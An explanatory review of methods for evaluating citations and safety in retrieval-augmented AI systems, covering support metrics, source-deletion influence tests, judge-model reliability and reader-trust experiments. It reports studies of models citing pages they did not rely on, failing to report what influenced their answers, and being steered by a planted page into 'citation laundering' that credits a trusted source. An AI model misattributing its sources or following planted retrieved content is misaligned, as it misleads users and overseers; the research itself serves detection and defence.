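The standard measures of citation support date from 2023. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the citations of four commercial products, where only 51.5% of sentences had full support. They defined

$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_{\text{supported}}}{n}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

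Recall is the share of the $n$ statements about the world that their citations, taken together, fully support. Precision is $(T_{fs} + T_{ps})/N$, where $N$ is the total number of citations and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their statement. $T_{ps}$ is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

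Suppose the shop's assistant makes four claims with five citations:

| Claim | Cited pages | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Goods must reach the warehouse within 30 days | Current policy | Full |
| Refunds go to the original card and take five days | Payments page, refund timetable | Each covers half |
| Return postage is free for faulty goods | Postage page | Full |
| Sale items qualify too | Current policy | None |

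Three of the four claims have full support, so recall is 0.75. Four of the five citations help support their claim, so precision is 0.8. Citing more pages can raise recall, but it lowers precision if the extra pages are irrelevant. If the assistant also cited the postage page for the refund claim, recall would stay at 0.75 and precision would fall to 4/6, or 0.67.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated these measures in a benchmark called ALCE. A classifier $\phi(a, s)$ returns 1 if text $a$ implies statement $s$ and 0 otherwise. A citation $c$ from a statement's set $C$ is irrelevant if

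$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

ALCE counts a citation as precise if its statement is fully supported and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the remaining citations support the statement without it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, counted 12 studies that had reused the whole ALCE framework, more than for any other framework.

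Gao and colleagues point out that a system could get almost perfect citation recall and precision by copying the top search result and citing it, even if it didn't answer the question well, so ALCE also scores fluency and correctness. Correct answers can also have poor citations. On ambiguous Wikipedia questions, ChatGPT's correctness score was 40.4% with five passages and 38.3% without any. But citation recall was 73.6% when the model had the passages and cited them itself, and only 26.7% when it answered from memory and software looked for sources afterward.

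### Judging a citation against the other sources

*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) objects to yes-or-no support checks because they consider only the cited text. In the paper's example, a science-fiction film script gets full marks for supporting a sentence about inertia, although a physics book would be a better source. A partly supportive citation can score zero even when the system retrieved nothing better. Some sentences have no source to cite, such as one that repeats the question or draws a conclusion from earlier sentences. Requiring a citation for every sentence would penalise "I cannot find an answer from your documents", which may be the safest reply.

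In their alternative, the annotator sees all the retrieved passages, the question and the full answer, and first decides whether each sentence draws on the passages, the question, earlier sentences or parametric knowledge. For sentences that draw on the passages, the annotator edits the citations, marking each deletion as misleading, substandard or redundant, and each addition as evidence, refinement or credibility. Finally, the annotator rates the sentence's citations from 1 to 5. If the assistant cited a forum post that happens to give the right 30 days, ALCE would accept it, but an annotator here could add the official policy for credibility and lower the rating.

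Xu and colleagues collected such ratings for 1,200 answers and built an automated version with GPT-4o. On the 1,000 test answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.668 with the human ratings. An older measure that combines recall and precision had a correlation of 0.219, but it used a much smaller classifier. A fairer comparison is the best older measure that also uses GPT-4o, which had a correlation of 0.526. Part of CiteEval's lead is due to the human raters and the automated version using the same CiteEval guidelines.

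Scoring citations against a single correct page can also penalise valid citations, because a document may state the same fact in several places. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined MMDocRAG, a benchmark in which systems cite passages and images from long documents. In 28% of 196 questions, a passage or image outside the answer key could supply a required fact on its own. The original scoring rewarded systems for citing every listed copy of a fact and penalised those that cited only one sufficient copy. Giving credit for equivalent evidence reversed 11.4% of the pairwise rankings among 65 systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th place, and a specially trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 20th to 4th.

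Rankings also depend on whether the tester scores the retrieved documents or the citations in the answer. Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues (2026), in *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability*, compared ordinary RAG with designs that search repeatedly or follow links between documents. Only 12% to 23% of what the link-following design, GraphRAG, gave the generator was relevant, the lowest share of any design. But the generator cited selectively, and 48% to 65% of its citations were relevant. GraphRAG also found relevant documents that ordinary search had missed, so scoring the answers' citations moved it from last place to first or joint first overall.

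The gain was clearest on questions from MuSiQue that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. GraphRAG's combined citation score on the two-step questions was 0.841, against 0.742 for ordinary RAG, and the gap was wider on questions with more steps. The test graph had linked only the relevant passages, which could have revealed the answer, so the team added links between irrelevant ones. GraphRAG's scores then fell by 0.02 to 0.09 but remained higher than ordinary RAG's. It is valid to score either the retrieved documents, which tests how much irrelevant material the generator has to ignore, or the answer, which tests what a reader will see.

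Akarsu and colleagues also found that judge models were unstable, even though the team had specified dated versions. They asked GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 whether each answer agreed with its retrieved documents, and repeated the test on the same 300 cases eleven weeks later. GPT-5.4 repeated its verdict 56% of the time, compared with 88% when it judged the cases twice on one day. GPT-4.1 repeated its verdicts about half the time, no better than chance, and had become far more lenient. Anyone using a benchmark to compare this year's systems with last year's should therefore judge both sets of answers on the same day.

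### Correct citations for answers the model already knew

Annotators who compare an answer with its sources can't tell whether a fact found in both came from the sources or from the model's training. Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from training and then cites a matching page. They tested for it in Command R+, a 2024 model trained to cite its sources. They took short phrases, usually two to four tokens long, from its cited answers and appended them without context to other documents. The model then answered the same questions again.

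When the same phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it in 12% of cases if the document was chosen at random, 57% if the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" is not evidence for a claim, so these citations suggest that the model was matching words. The 57% is not an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, because the documents were altered to induce citations and the model might have cited some of them anyway.

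Khan and Bhuyan added a control for such baseline changes and found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The agents post-rationalised about as often as the model they started from, with one doing so slightly more often. This is understandable because the reward was the same whether the answer came from the cited page or from memory.

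*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests for parametric answers, which come from the model's memory rather than the retrieved documents, by editing a fact. The tester picks a value found in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaces it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, and runs the question again. If 30 days is changed to 45, an assistant that answers 45 used the documents, and one that still answers 30 relied on memory. The tester excludes questions that contain the original value and discards cases where the new answer contains both values or neither.

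Because the edit changes every copy at once, the assistant can't find the old value on another page, but the test doesn't show which page the assistant used. The size of the change could also affect the result, since ClashEval found that models reject large errors more often than small ones. An assistant might take "30 days" from the original policy but reject "300 days" in the edited one. The test would then label the "30 days" answer parametric, although the assistant had read it from the page. Trying several false values would show how often this happens.

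Models are poor at reporting what they relied on, although asking them would be easier than testing it. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions with a suggested answer from the user, and asked them to end by naming any supplied information their answer depended on. To test whether the answer depended on the suggestion, they removed the suggestion and ran each question four more times. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave the same answer at most once in the four runs without it.

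Nine of the models credited an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also credited suggestions in 23% of cases where they had made no difference. These results concern user suggestions, and models may acknowledge the influence of retrieved pages more often because citing them is expected. The team also trained Qwen3-8B on the results of its own removal tests, including some with retrieved passages. On user suggestions, the model's accuracy, averaged over influential and non-influential cases, rose from 49%, about the level of guessing (50%), to 86%. Models can therefore learn to report influence better, but this training depends on removal tests.

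### Source deletion and the causal citation gap

Source deletion applies the same idea to each retrieved document in turn. Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, compares the model's probabilities for the answer with and without source $s_i$:

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid q, S)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid q, S \setminus \{s_i\})\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $S$ is the set of retrieved sources. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if removing the source leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart. The calculation leaves out the citation marks, so it measures influence on the content of the answer. If the answer cites source $b$, the causal citation gap is

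$$\mathrm{CCG} = \max_i \Delta_i - \Delta_b$$

This is the largest influence of any source minus the influence of the cited source.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the shop's assistant receives only the planted page and the current policy, and can answer only "90 days" or "30 days". With both pages, it gives "90 days" a probability of 0.95. Without the planted page, this falls to 0.10, so the planted page's influence is

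$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.10} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.90} \approx 2.0$$

Without the current policy, the probability of "90 days" rises to 0.997, so the policy's influence by the same formula is about 0.1. If the assistant answers "90 days", the gap is 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9 when it cites the policy and zero when it cites the planted page.

A support check would also reject the policy as a source for "90 days". But because it compares only the claim and the cited text, it would also reject the citation if the assistant had made up the figure or misread a genuine page. The operator wouldn't learn that another page produced the answer, or which page to remove. Guo tried such a check with a strict judge model, and it also rejected 59% of the citations in clean runs.

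The gap also can't distinguish a faithful citation from one attached to an answer the assistant recalled from training. If the assistant recalls "30 days" and cites the policy, removing any page has little effect. The influences might be 0.05 for the policy and 0.02 for the planted page, and the gap would be zero. A benchmark should therefore report the cited source's influence along with the gap.

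Guo used these measures to study cases where an attacker controls one retrieved source while the others still include correct evidence. The experiments measured how often a system commits what Guo calls citation laundering, which means giving a chosen wrong answer and crediting it to a specific trusted source that contains no evidence for it. The table gives results for six open-weight models on one question collection, with 100 questions per condition. The planted text contained no instructions to the model.

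| Model | Cites the trusted source, clean run | Wrong answer, under attack | Wrong answer citing the trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the chosen wrong answer to 1% of questions in the clean run and 68% with the planted text, but it gave that answer and also credited the trusted source on only 13%. Changing a model's answer was therefore much easier than controlling its citation. Gemma-4-E4B credited the trusted source most often, in 64% of cases. Its rate rose to 84% when the planted text contained an explicit instruction, but that figure is closer to a measure of prompt injection.

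Guo calls Gemma-4-E4B the most citation-prone model and concludes that vulnerability increases with a model's readiness to cite, but the table gives little support for this. Although a model that almost never cites can't launder a citation, three of the other models cited the trusted source more often than Gemma in clean runs and were less vulnerable. Six models are too few to show what made Gemma different.

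The deletion tests also lower the headline rate. Of the 13 laundering cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the planted source had the most influence in only five. In seven, the cited source did, and Guo treats those citations as honest. That reading is doubtful, because KL divergence has no direction. In the shop example, the policy's influence of 0.1 came from arguing against the answer. A trusted source with no evidence for the wrong answer could likewise have a large influence by opposing it. A signed measure avoids this ambiguity:

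$$\ln p(y \mid q, S) - \ln p(y \mid q, S \setminus \{s_i\})$$

where $y$ is the answer given. For "90 days", this is about +2.25 for the planted page and −0.05 for the policy. Guo used a signed measure for five other versions of the attack, and the planted source had the largest influence in all 100 wrong answers checked.

The gap had limited success as a practical defence. With a threshold based on clean runs of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it flagged six of the 13 laundering cases and wrongly flagged about 15% of other cited answers. The threshold did not transfer to other models. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the gap was zero in at least 95% of clean runs, whereas for Qwen3-4B the 95th percentile was 101.8. Testers therefore need to calibrate the threshold for each model, and the threshold may be useless for a model whose ordinary citations have little to do with what shaped its answers.

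### Surface features that attract citations

A model's citations can change when documents are labeled with a different type of author, even if their text stays the same. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) told three models whether a person or a language model had written each document, and then swapped the labels. When the relevant passage was human-written, 59.9% of Llama 3's citations were correct with accurate labels and 44.8% with the labels reversed. When the relevant passage was machine-written, labeling it as human-written raised the share of correct citations from 45.4% to 57.2%.

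The labels changed the correctness of the answers by less than three percentage points in both comparisons, so they mostly affected the citations. GPT-4 showed the same preference for text labelled as human, with differences of about six points. The retrievers tested by Huang and colleagues often ranked machine-written text higher, so the same RAG system could favour machine-written text when searching and text labelled as human when citing.

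A source's position also affects how often it is cited. In Guo's clean runs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B cited the first source in 6% of answers, the second in 25% and the third in 20%. A test that always puts the correct document in the same place would partly measure the effect of position, so the order should vary between questions.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other. If a copied part made the model start or stop citing, it had a role in the decision. For the capital of Uganda, one early signal came from the match between "Uganda" in the document and "Uganda" in the question. Activity at the point where the model writes the answer was not among the strongest influences, which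 suggests that the model chooses its citation partly through a separate process.

The experiment doesn't establish that matching names alone triggers a citation, because the relevant documents contained both the name and the answer, while the irrelevant ones contained neither. Testing a page that mentions Uganda but not its capital would separate the two effects. The analysis also covers only one small model and questions built on a single template. Still, the components it identified affect citations, since weakening some of them removed nine of 13 spurious citations with only a small loss of accuracy.

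### The cost and limits of deleting sources

Testing every source separately takes one run with all $k$ documents and one with each document removed, or $k + 1$ runs per question. Ten documents would take 11 runs, or 41 if each deletion were repeated four times, as Zhou and colleagues do to separate influence from random variation.

In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) switched off source deletion when they ran their system on all 7,405 questions because it was impractical at that scale. The aggregate influence score of zero therefore doesn't show that the sources had no influence. They did use deletion on individual examples, classifying each source by whether the answer cited it and whether removing it changed the output. In one example, a cited source had only weak influence, while seven uncited sources changed the output.

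That example is less surprising than it looks, because a source counts as influential if its score is at or above the median for that question, so about half of the ten documents usually qualify. With a limit of two citations, at least three uncited documents would normally be "influential" whatever the model did. The software also didn't provide probabilities, so the score is based on changes in the output's wording, and a harmless rephrasing can count as influence. Faizan and Alharthi also note that a source may change the probabilities without changing the words, in which case the score misses its influence.

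Duplicate sources cause a more basic problem. Suppose two forum pages both give "90 days" and either is enough to produce that answer. Removing either page alone doesn't change the answer, so neither appears to have any influence, but removing both does change it. Yuan and colleagues measured this effect by covering facts in long documents. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gave 86.2% of its correct answers when only the place listed in the answer key was covered, but 31.0% when every copy was covered. Across four models, 41% to 56% of correct answers survived covering the listed place but not covering every copy. Covering the same area of random text changed far fewer answers (3.7% to 10.1%), so the loss of the fact was the main cause. Each figure is based on only 25 to 32 answers per model, from documents chosen because they contained copies.

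Testers can instead delete documents in different combinations and average the results. Suppose the two forum pages together have an influence of 2.0, and either alone would have the same effect. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each page adds over every order in which the pages could be added. The first page adds 2.0 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 1.0. But ten documents have 1,024 possible combinations. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) reports that the calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents, and that treating documents as independent is unrealistic because pages retrieved for one question tend to overlap.

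When copies of a passage share the credit, each one also looks less important. Yuan and colleagues tested a method that needs less computation and estimates influence from 128 random deletions. With this method, the passage in the answer key got about a third of the score it would have had without copies. They recommend finding the copies first and removing them as a group. Their automatic search was imperfect, but removing the copies it found had 78% of the extra effect of removing every copy the annotators had marked.

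Group deletion shows that an answer depends on a fact, but not which copy of the fact the model used. An operator removing false information may not need to know, since every copy has to go, but the source matters more when checking a citation. If the official policy and a forum post both give 30 days, the assistant may have taken the figure from the post and cited the policy, and deleting the pages one at a time or together wouldn't reveal this.

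## Judging whether the answer is wrong, harmful or believed

Deleting the planted page can show that it produced the answer "90 days", but not that the answer is wrong or that any customer believed it. In benchmarks, the labels "misleading" and "unsafe" may refer to any of four outcomes, and each needs to be scored separately.

| Outcome | Example at the shop | What a tester needs to score it |
|---|---|---|
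| False answer | "You have 90 days" | A reference answer, with a date if the facts can change |
| True but one-sided answer | "Customers call our returns policy fair", when half of the reviews call it harsh | A list of the facts or views that a fair answer would include |
| Harmful answer to a harmful request | Working instructions for returns fraud | A policy that defines harm, and a check that the answer would really help |
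| False belief | A customer posts a parcel on day 60, sure of a refund | Human readers, some of whom see a different version |

These scores can't be averaged into one, because they sometimes conflict. Accuracy improves an answer about returns but makes a guide to fraud more dangerous. A one-sided answer can pass every accuracy check, so Lai and colleagues measured coverage and slant instead. A false answer does little damage if its readers don't trust it.

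### Harmful answers from harmless documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether models are safer when they answer from a trustworthy corpus. They used eleven models and 5,592 questions that a system should refuse to answer. For each question, the model received five Wikipedia passages from a retriever and an instruction to use only those. In the comparison condition, it received no passages. A judge model, Llama Guard 2, then labelled every answer safe or unsafe.

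Retrieval markedly changed how eight of the eleven models behaved, mostly by making them give many more unsafe answers. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories they fell into rose from 7 to all 16. Yet in 94.7% of cases, none of the five passages contained a harmful answer to the question. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for six of the models.

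| Model | No retrieval | Safe passages | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe passages were much more dangerous individually, but they were too rare to account for the total. For Llama 3 8B,

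$$0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\% \approx 7.5\% + 1.7\% = 9.2\%$$

so about 82% of its unsafe answers followed safe passages.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use, for instance by turning a text on countering climate change denial into material promoting it. In other cases, the model added harmful details from its training, although the prompt had told it to use only the passages. The researchers suspect that safety training carries over poorly to summarising sources because the task is so unlike the situations that training covers. A single passage was enough to change a model's behaviour, and more passages tended to make it worse.

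The last two columns of the table don't isolate the effect of an unsafe passage, because the two columns cover different questions. Most of the unsafe passages were retrieved for questions about malicious software, which models might answer more readily whatever they retrieve. To separate the effect of the passage from that of the question, a tester has to give the model the same question with different documents.

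Retrieval also changed which attacks worked. Prompts optimised to break Llama 3 8B's safeguards without retrieval mostly failed once the model had documents. A safety test without retrieval can therefore overstate some dangers of a RAG system and miss others.

### The same request with four sets of documents

For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) used a language model to write harmful questions that specific Wikipedia articles can answer, then selected 346 covering 20 kinds of harm. They skipped the retriever and ran a controlled comparison, giving five open-weight models each question in four conditions: with no documents, with an article that contains at least part of the answer, with articles on the topic that don't contain the answer, and with random harmless articles.

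The table gives the share of responses that conveyed the harmful information correctly, so lower is better.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | On-topic articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
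| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model was far more likely to give the answer when supplied with an article that contained it. All the articles came from Wikipedia, so this can happen without an attacker if nobody has checked the corpus line by line. Differences in general competence don't explain which models resisted. On harmless questions with the answer supplied, all five scored between 82% and 92%, and the best of them, Phi-4, was the least likely to pass on harmful information. Across the five models, the score on harmless questions and the likelihood of passing on harmful information had a correlation of −0.70. Indira Saravanan and Fraser suggest that more capable models may also have better safeguards, but with only five models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

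Three safety judges also voted on whether each response was harmful. By this measure, too, every model gave harmful responses most often when it was given the article with the answer. With on-topic articles, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful responses about as often as without documents, or less often. Phi-4 gave slightly more, though still very few, and only Qwen gave clearly more. In one case, Qwen first said that the documents lacked the information and then supplied the method from memory.

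These results confirm An and colleagues' main warning, that a model that is safe without documents may not be safe with them. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents but the least safe when given either the answer or on-topic articles. The results also confirm that harmless documents can lead a model to reveal harmful knowledge it already has. But they suggest that this is a weakness of particular models, whereas An and colleagues found it in most of those they tested.

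The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. An and colleagues included requests for persuasive texts and for legal or financial advice, which a model can fulfil from general knowledge if it doesn't refuse. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left those categories out and asked for specific information, which a small model may lack. The two studies also had no model version in common, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

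Every model gave the fewest harmful responses when it was given the random articles. Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that a long context alone isn't enough to make a model unsafe. This is a weak test of length, though, because some of the random articles were very short. In the published example, one of the three is 32 characters long. The prompt also told the models to answer only from the documents, and an article about gardening contains no information they could use to answer a question about a crime.

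### Refusal, abstention and failure to find the answer

A model may give no harmful information because it refuses a harmful request, because it abstains when the documents don't contain the answer, or because it fails to find an answer that they do contain. A scorer that looks only for harmful content counts all three responses as safe, but only the refusal shows that the model has a safeguard.

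A model that is bad at reading documents can look safe to a tester, as Gemma 7B did. It was one of the safest models with retrieval in An and colleagues' results. They then gave all eleven models 445 harmless questions along with passages that contained the answers. Gemma declined to answer 22.2% of them and got 42.5% right, while no other model declined more than 4.7% or scored below 63%. Gemma often responded that the passages held no relevant information when they did. A newer version that reads documents better could be more dangerous with the same safeguards.

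Abstaining because the retrieved documents lack an answer is not a reliable safeguard, since the model may give the harmful information once a document contains it. Gemma 3 12B gave the harmful information in 2.0% of cases with random articles and in 74.9% with an article that had the answer. A refusal can also explain that the request is dangerous and point the user to help, whereas "the documents don't mention this" implies that the request was fine and the search just didn't find an answer.

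The tester has to know what the documents contain to tell these responses apart. If they contain a harmful answer and the model declines to give it, the model has either refused or failed to find it. A matching set of harmless questions shows how often the model fails to find answers in general. If the documents don't contain the answer, a plain "I don't know" is the right response to a harmless question, but in response to a harmful one it is little evidence of whether the model's safeguards work.

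*I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) applies a similar design to ordinary abstention. It pairs 30 questions about facts, preferences and moral choices with three contexts each: one that contains a full answer, one with the answer removed, and one that belongs to another question. The incomplete context is the most useful because it looks relevant, and a system that doesn't check for the answer will fill the gap from memory. The paper's system estimates its certainty from the cosine similarities between question, context and answer, which would detect an irrelevant context but not a false one. The shop's planted page repeats the customer's question, so this method would assign high certainty to the answer "90 days".

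Responses don't always fit one label. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a judge model sort the refusals by reason, it agreed with human annotators on about 85% of 100 examples. In nearly all the disagreements, the annotators thought the response wasn't a refusal, because the answering model had said it lacked the documents but then answered anyway. Other responses said both that the documents had no information and that the request was unethical. A scorer should therefore record what the response reveals separately from the reason it gives, and allow more than one reason.

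### How far judge models agree

All of these results rest on judge models, and agreement between judges can look better than it is. If harmful answers are rare, two judges will agree most of the time just by calling nearly everything safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one flags an answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

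In RAG-Safety-Bench, Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.1% of responses as unsafe and WildGuard flagged 19.6%. Two judges with those rates would agree on 72% of responses by chance. Their kappa was 0.66, which corresponds to agreement on about 90%. The third judge, ShieldGemma, agreed less with the other two, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.48.

An and colleagues report that Llama Guard 2 agreed with another safety judge 85% of the time, and take this as a sign of good accuracy. It is hard to tell whether 85% is high without knowing how often each judge flagged an answer. If both had flagged 10% of answers, they would have agreed 82% of the time by chance alone, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.17.

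The three judges in RAG-Safety-Bench disagree partly because they define "unsafe" differently. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the responses about fraud, against 14.8% for Llama Guard and 16.2% for WildGuard. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, but not fraud. The benchmark counts a response as unsafe if two of the three judges flag it, which is a harder threshold to meet for some kinds of harm than for others. A response about fraud in effect needs flags from both Llama Guard and WildGuard, while a response about explosives can be flagged by any two judges.

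Several judges can also make the same mistake. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found responses that gave correct harmful information but that the judges rated safe, in some cases because the model had added that the information was for educational purposes only. Two people checked 100 of the accuracy labels and agreed with the judge model on 95% and 96% of them, with a kappa of at least 0.90. Nobody checked the three safety judges this way. The accuracy figures in the table above are therefore better established than the harm rates, though they measure something slightly different.

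A judge may also change its verdict because of text that shouldn't matter. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) had five safety judges rate the same answers twice, once with only the user's question and once with five harmless retrieved documents added to it. Verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases on average and in about 15% for the worst judge. The team checked 150 flips by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong and the rest from wrong to right. If that sample is typical, the documents lowered the judges' accuracy by a net 2.4 percentage points ($8.4 \times (0.64 - 0.36)$). This modest net loss understates how often verdicts changed, because the corrections offset many of the new errors.

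A tester who wants to know only whether an answer is harmful can avoid this problem by not showing the judge the documents. But a judge of groundedness, meaning whether the answer agrees with the retrieved documents, has to read them. Akarsu and colleagues found that such judges' verdicts were unstable over time, and Korn's judge often wrongly labelled answers as both correct and open about a contradiction. Liang and colleagues' judge did much better, but it worked from prepared lists of true and distorted statements. Judges seem to do best when the tester has already largely decided what counts as right.

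### How judge errors change a reported rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate the effect of a judge's mistakes. They write about correct and incorrect answers, but the same formula works for unsafe ones. Let $\theta$ be the true share of unsafe answers. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of unsafe answers that it flags, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of safe answers that it clears. On average, it will report

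$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and retrieval raises a system's true rate of unsafe answers from 2% to 10%. Without retrieval, the judge correctly flags 1.8% of all answers and wrongly flags 4.9%, for a reported rate of 6.7%. With retrieval, the reported rate is 13.5%, about double, although the true rate is five times as high.

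If the tester knows the judge's error rates, solving for $\theta$ recovers the truth:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the second case, this gives $(0.135 - 0.05)/0.85 = 0.10$, as it should.

The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the two conditions. Suppose the true rate of unsafe answers is 2% with and without retrieval, but the judge's specificity is 98% on short refusals and 90% on long answers full of quotations. The reported rate then rises from 3.8% to 11.6%, so retrieval appears to have tripled the rate of unsafe answers. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* is open to this objection because An and colleagues checked their judge against another judge, not against people in each condition. They did read some of the unsafe answers and describe plainly harmful content, so judge error is unlikely to account for the whole rise.

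*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly advises that testers comparing models must justify applying one set of error rates to several of them. The paper adds that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can reverse their order.

A judge's error rates are estimated from answers that people have labelled, and a precise estimate takes many labels. For a judge with a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 90%, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels are needed to narrow a typical confidence interval to ten points, even with an unlimited number of test answers. Rare harms are even harder to measure. In the example with a true rate of 2%, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. With 100 labelled safe answers, the corrected rate has a margin of plus or minus about five points, so the tester couldn't distinguish 2% from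 zero. In that case, most of the human labelling should go to safe answers.

### Whether citations make readers trust wrong answers

No judge model can establish that readers believe an answer. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 4,927 people in the United States. Everyone read answers from Google's AI search to the same nine queries, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. One group saw the answers with their clickable references, and another saw the same text without them. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was.

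References raised the average rating by 0.091 points, a statistically significant but small effect. It is equivalent to one reader in eleven giving a rating one point higher. To test bad references, Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Ratings fell by 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant.

Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that readers didn't react to one bad link. They replaced only one link in each altered answer, so the comparison doesn't show how readers would react to several bad ones. The estimate for irrelevant links, where the page opens but doesn't back the claim, is also very imprecise, and this is the case closest to missing citation support. The estimated change was −0.009, with a standard error of 0.066, so the true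 effect could be a loss of trust as large as the entire gain from including references.

Altering a link also doesn't make the answer false, but two of the answers were already wrong. When asked how to fight inflation, Google's system listed some measures that governments use against deflation and cited an article about deflation. Its answer about vaccines recommended a booster for a much narrower age range than the cited article did. References significantly increased trust in the inflation answer but not in the vaccine one. The researchers hadn't planned these two questions as a test of false answers, but the inflation result is the study's most direct evidence that a citation can make people trust a wrong answer more.

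Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, varied whether the answer was right. Each of 5,151 American users of generative AI saw a screenshot of one answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a medicine. Some screenshots had source icons below the answer, some had a label showing the system's confidence, and some had neither. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated correct answers 3.78 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. Most of them evidently couldn't tell the difference, even when the wrong answer gave a starting dose five times the correct one.

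Answers with source icons had the highest average accuracy rating, 3.79, but no difference between the types of label was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the labels no longer affected trust, which depended far more on correctness than on anything else. This offers little reassurance about search engines, because they don't tell users afterwards which answers were wrong. Participants saw only screenshots, so the experiment measures the impression that icons make, not what people learn by opening a source.

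Other studies suggest that citations can help readers who use them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones, especially when the interface highlighted inconsistencies. The paper also reports a similar result for chatbots that analyse data. Citations linking to the steps and results of the analysis raised belief in correct claims and lowered belief in incorrect ones.

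These findings don't necessarily contradict Li and Aral's. Readers can only catch an error through a citation if they check it, and many don't. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) observed 20 people using the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but the participants felt no need to open them. The study had no comparison group, so it shows the behaviour but not how common it is. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), a controlled experiment on RAG answers, found that the response people trusted more was not always the better one.

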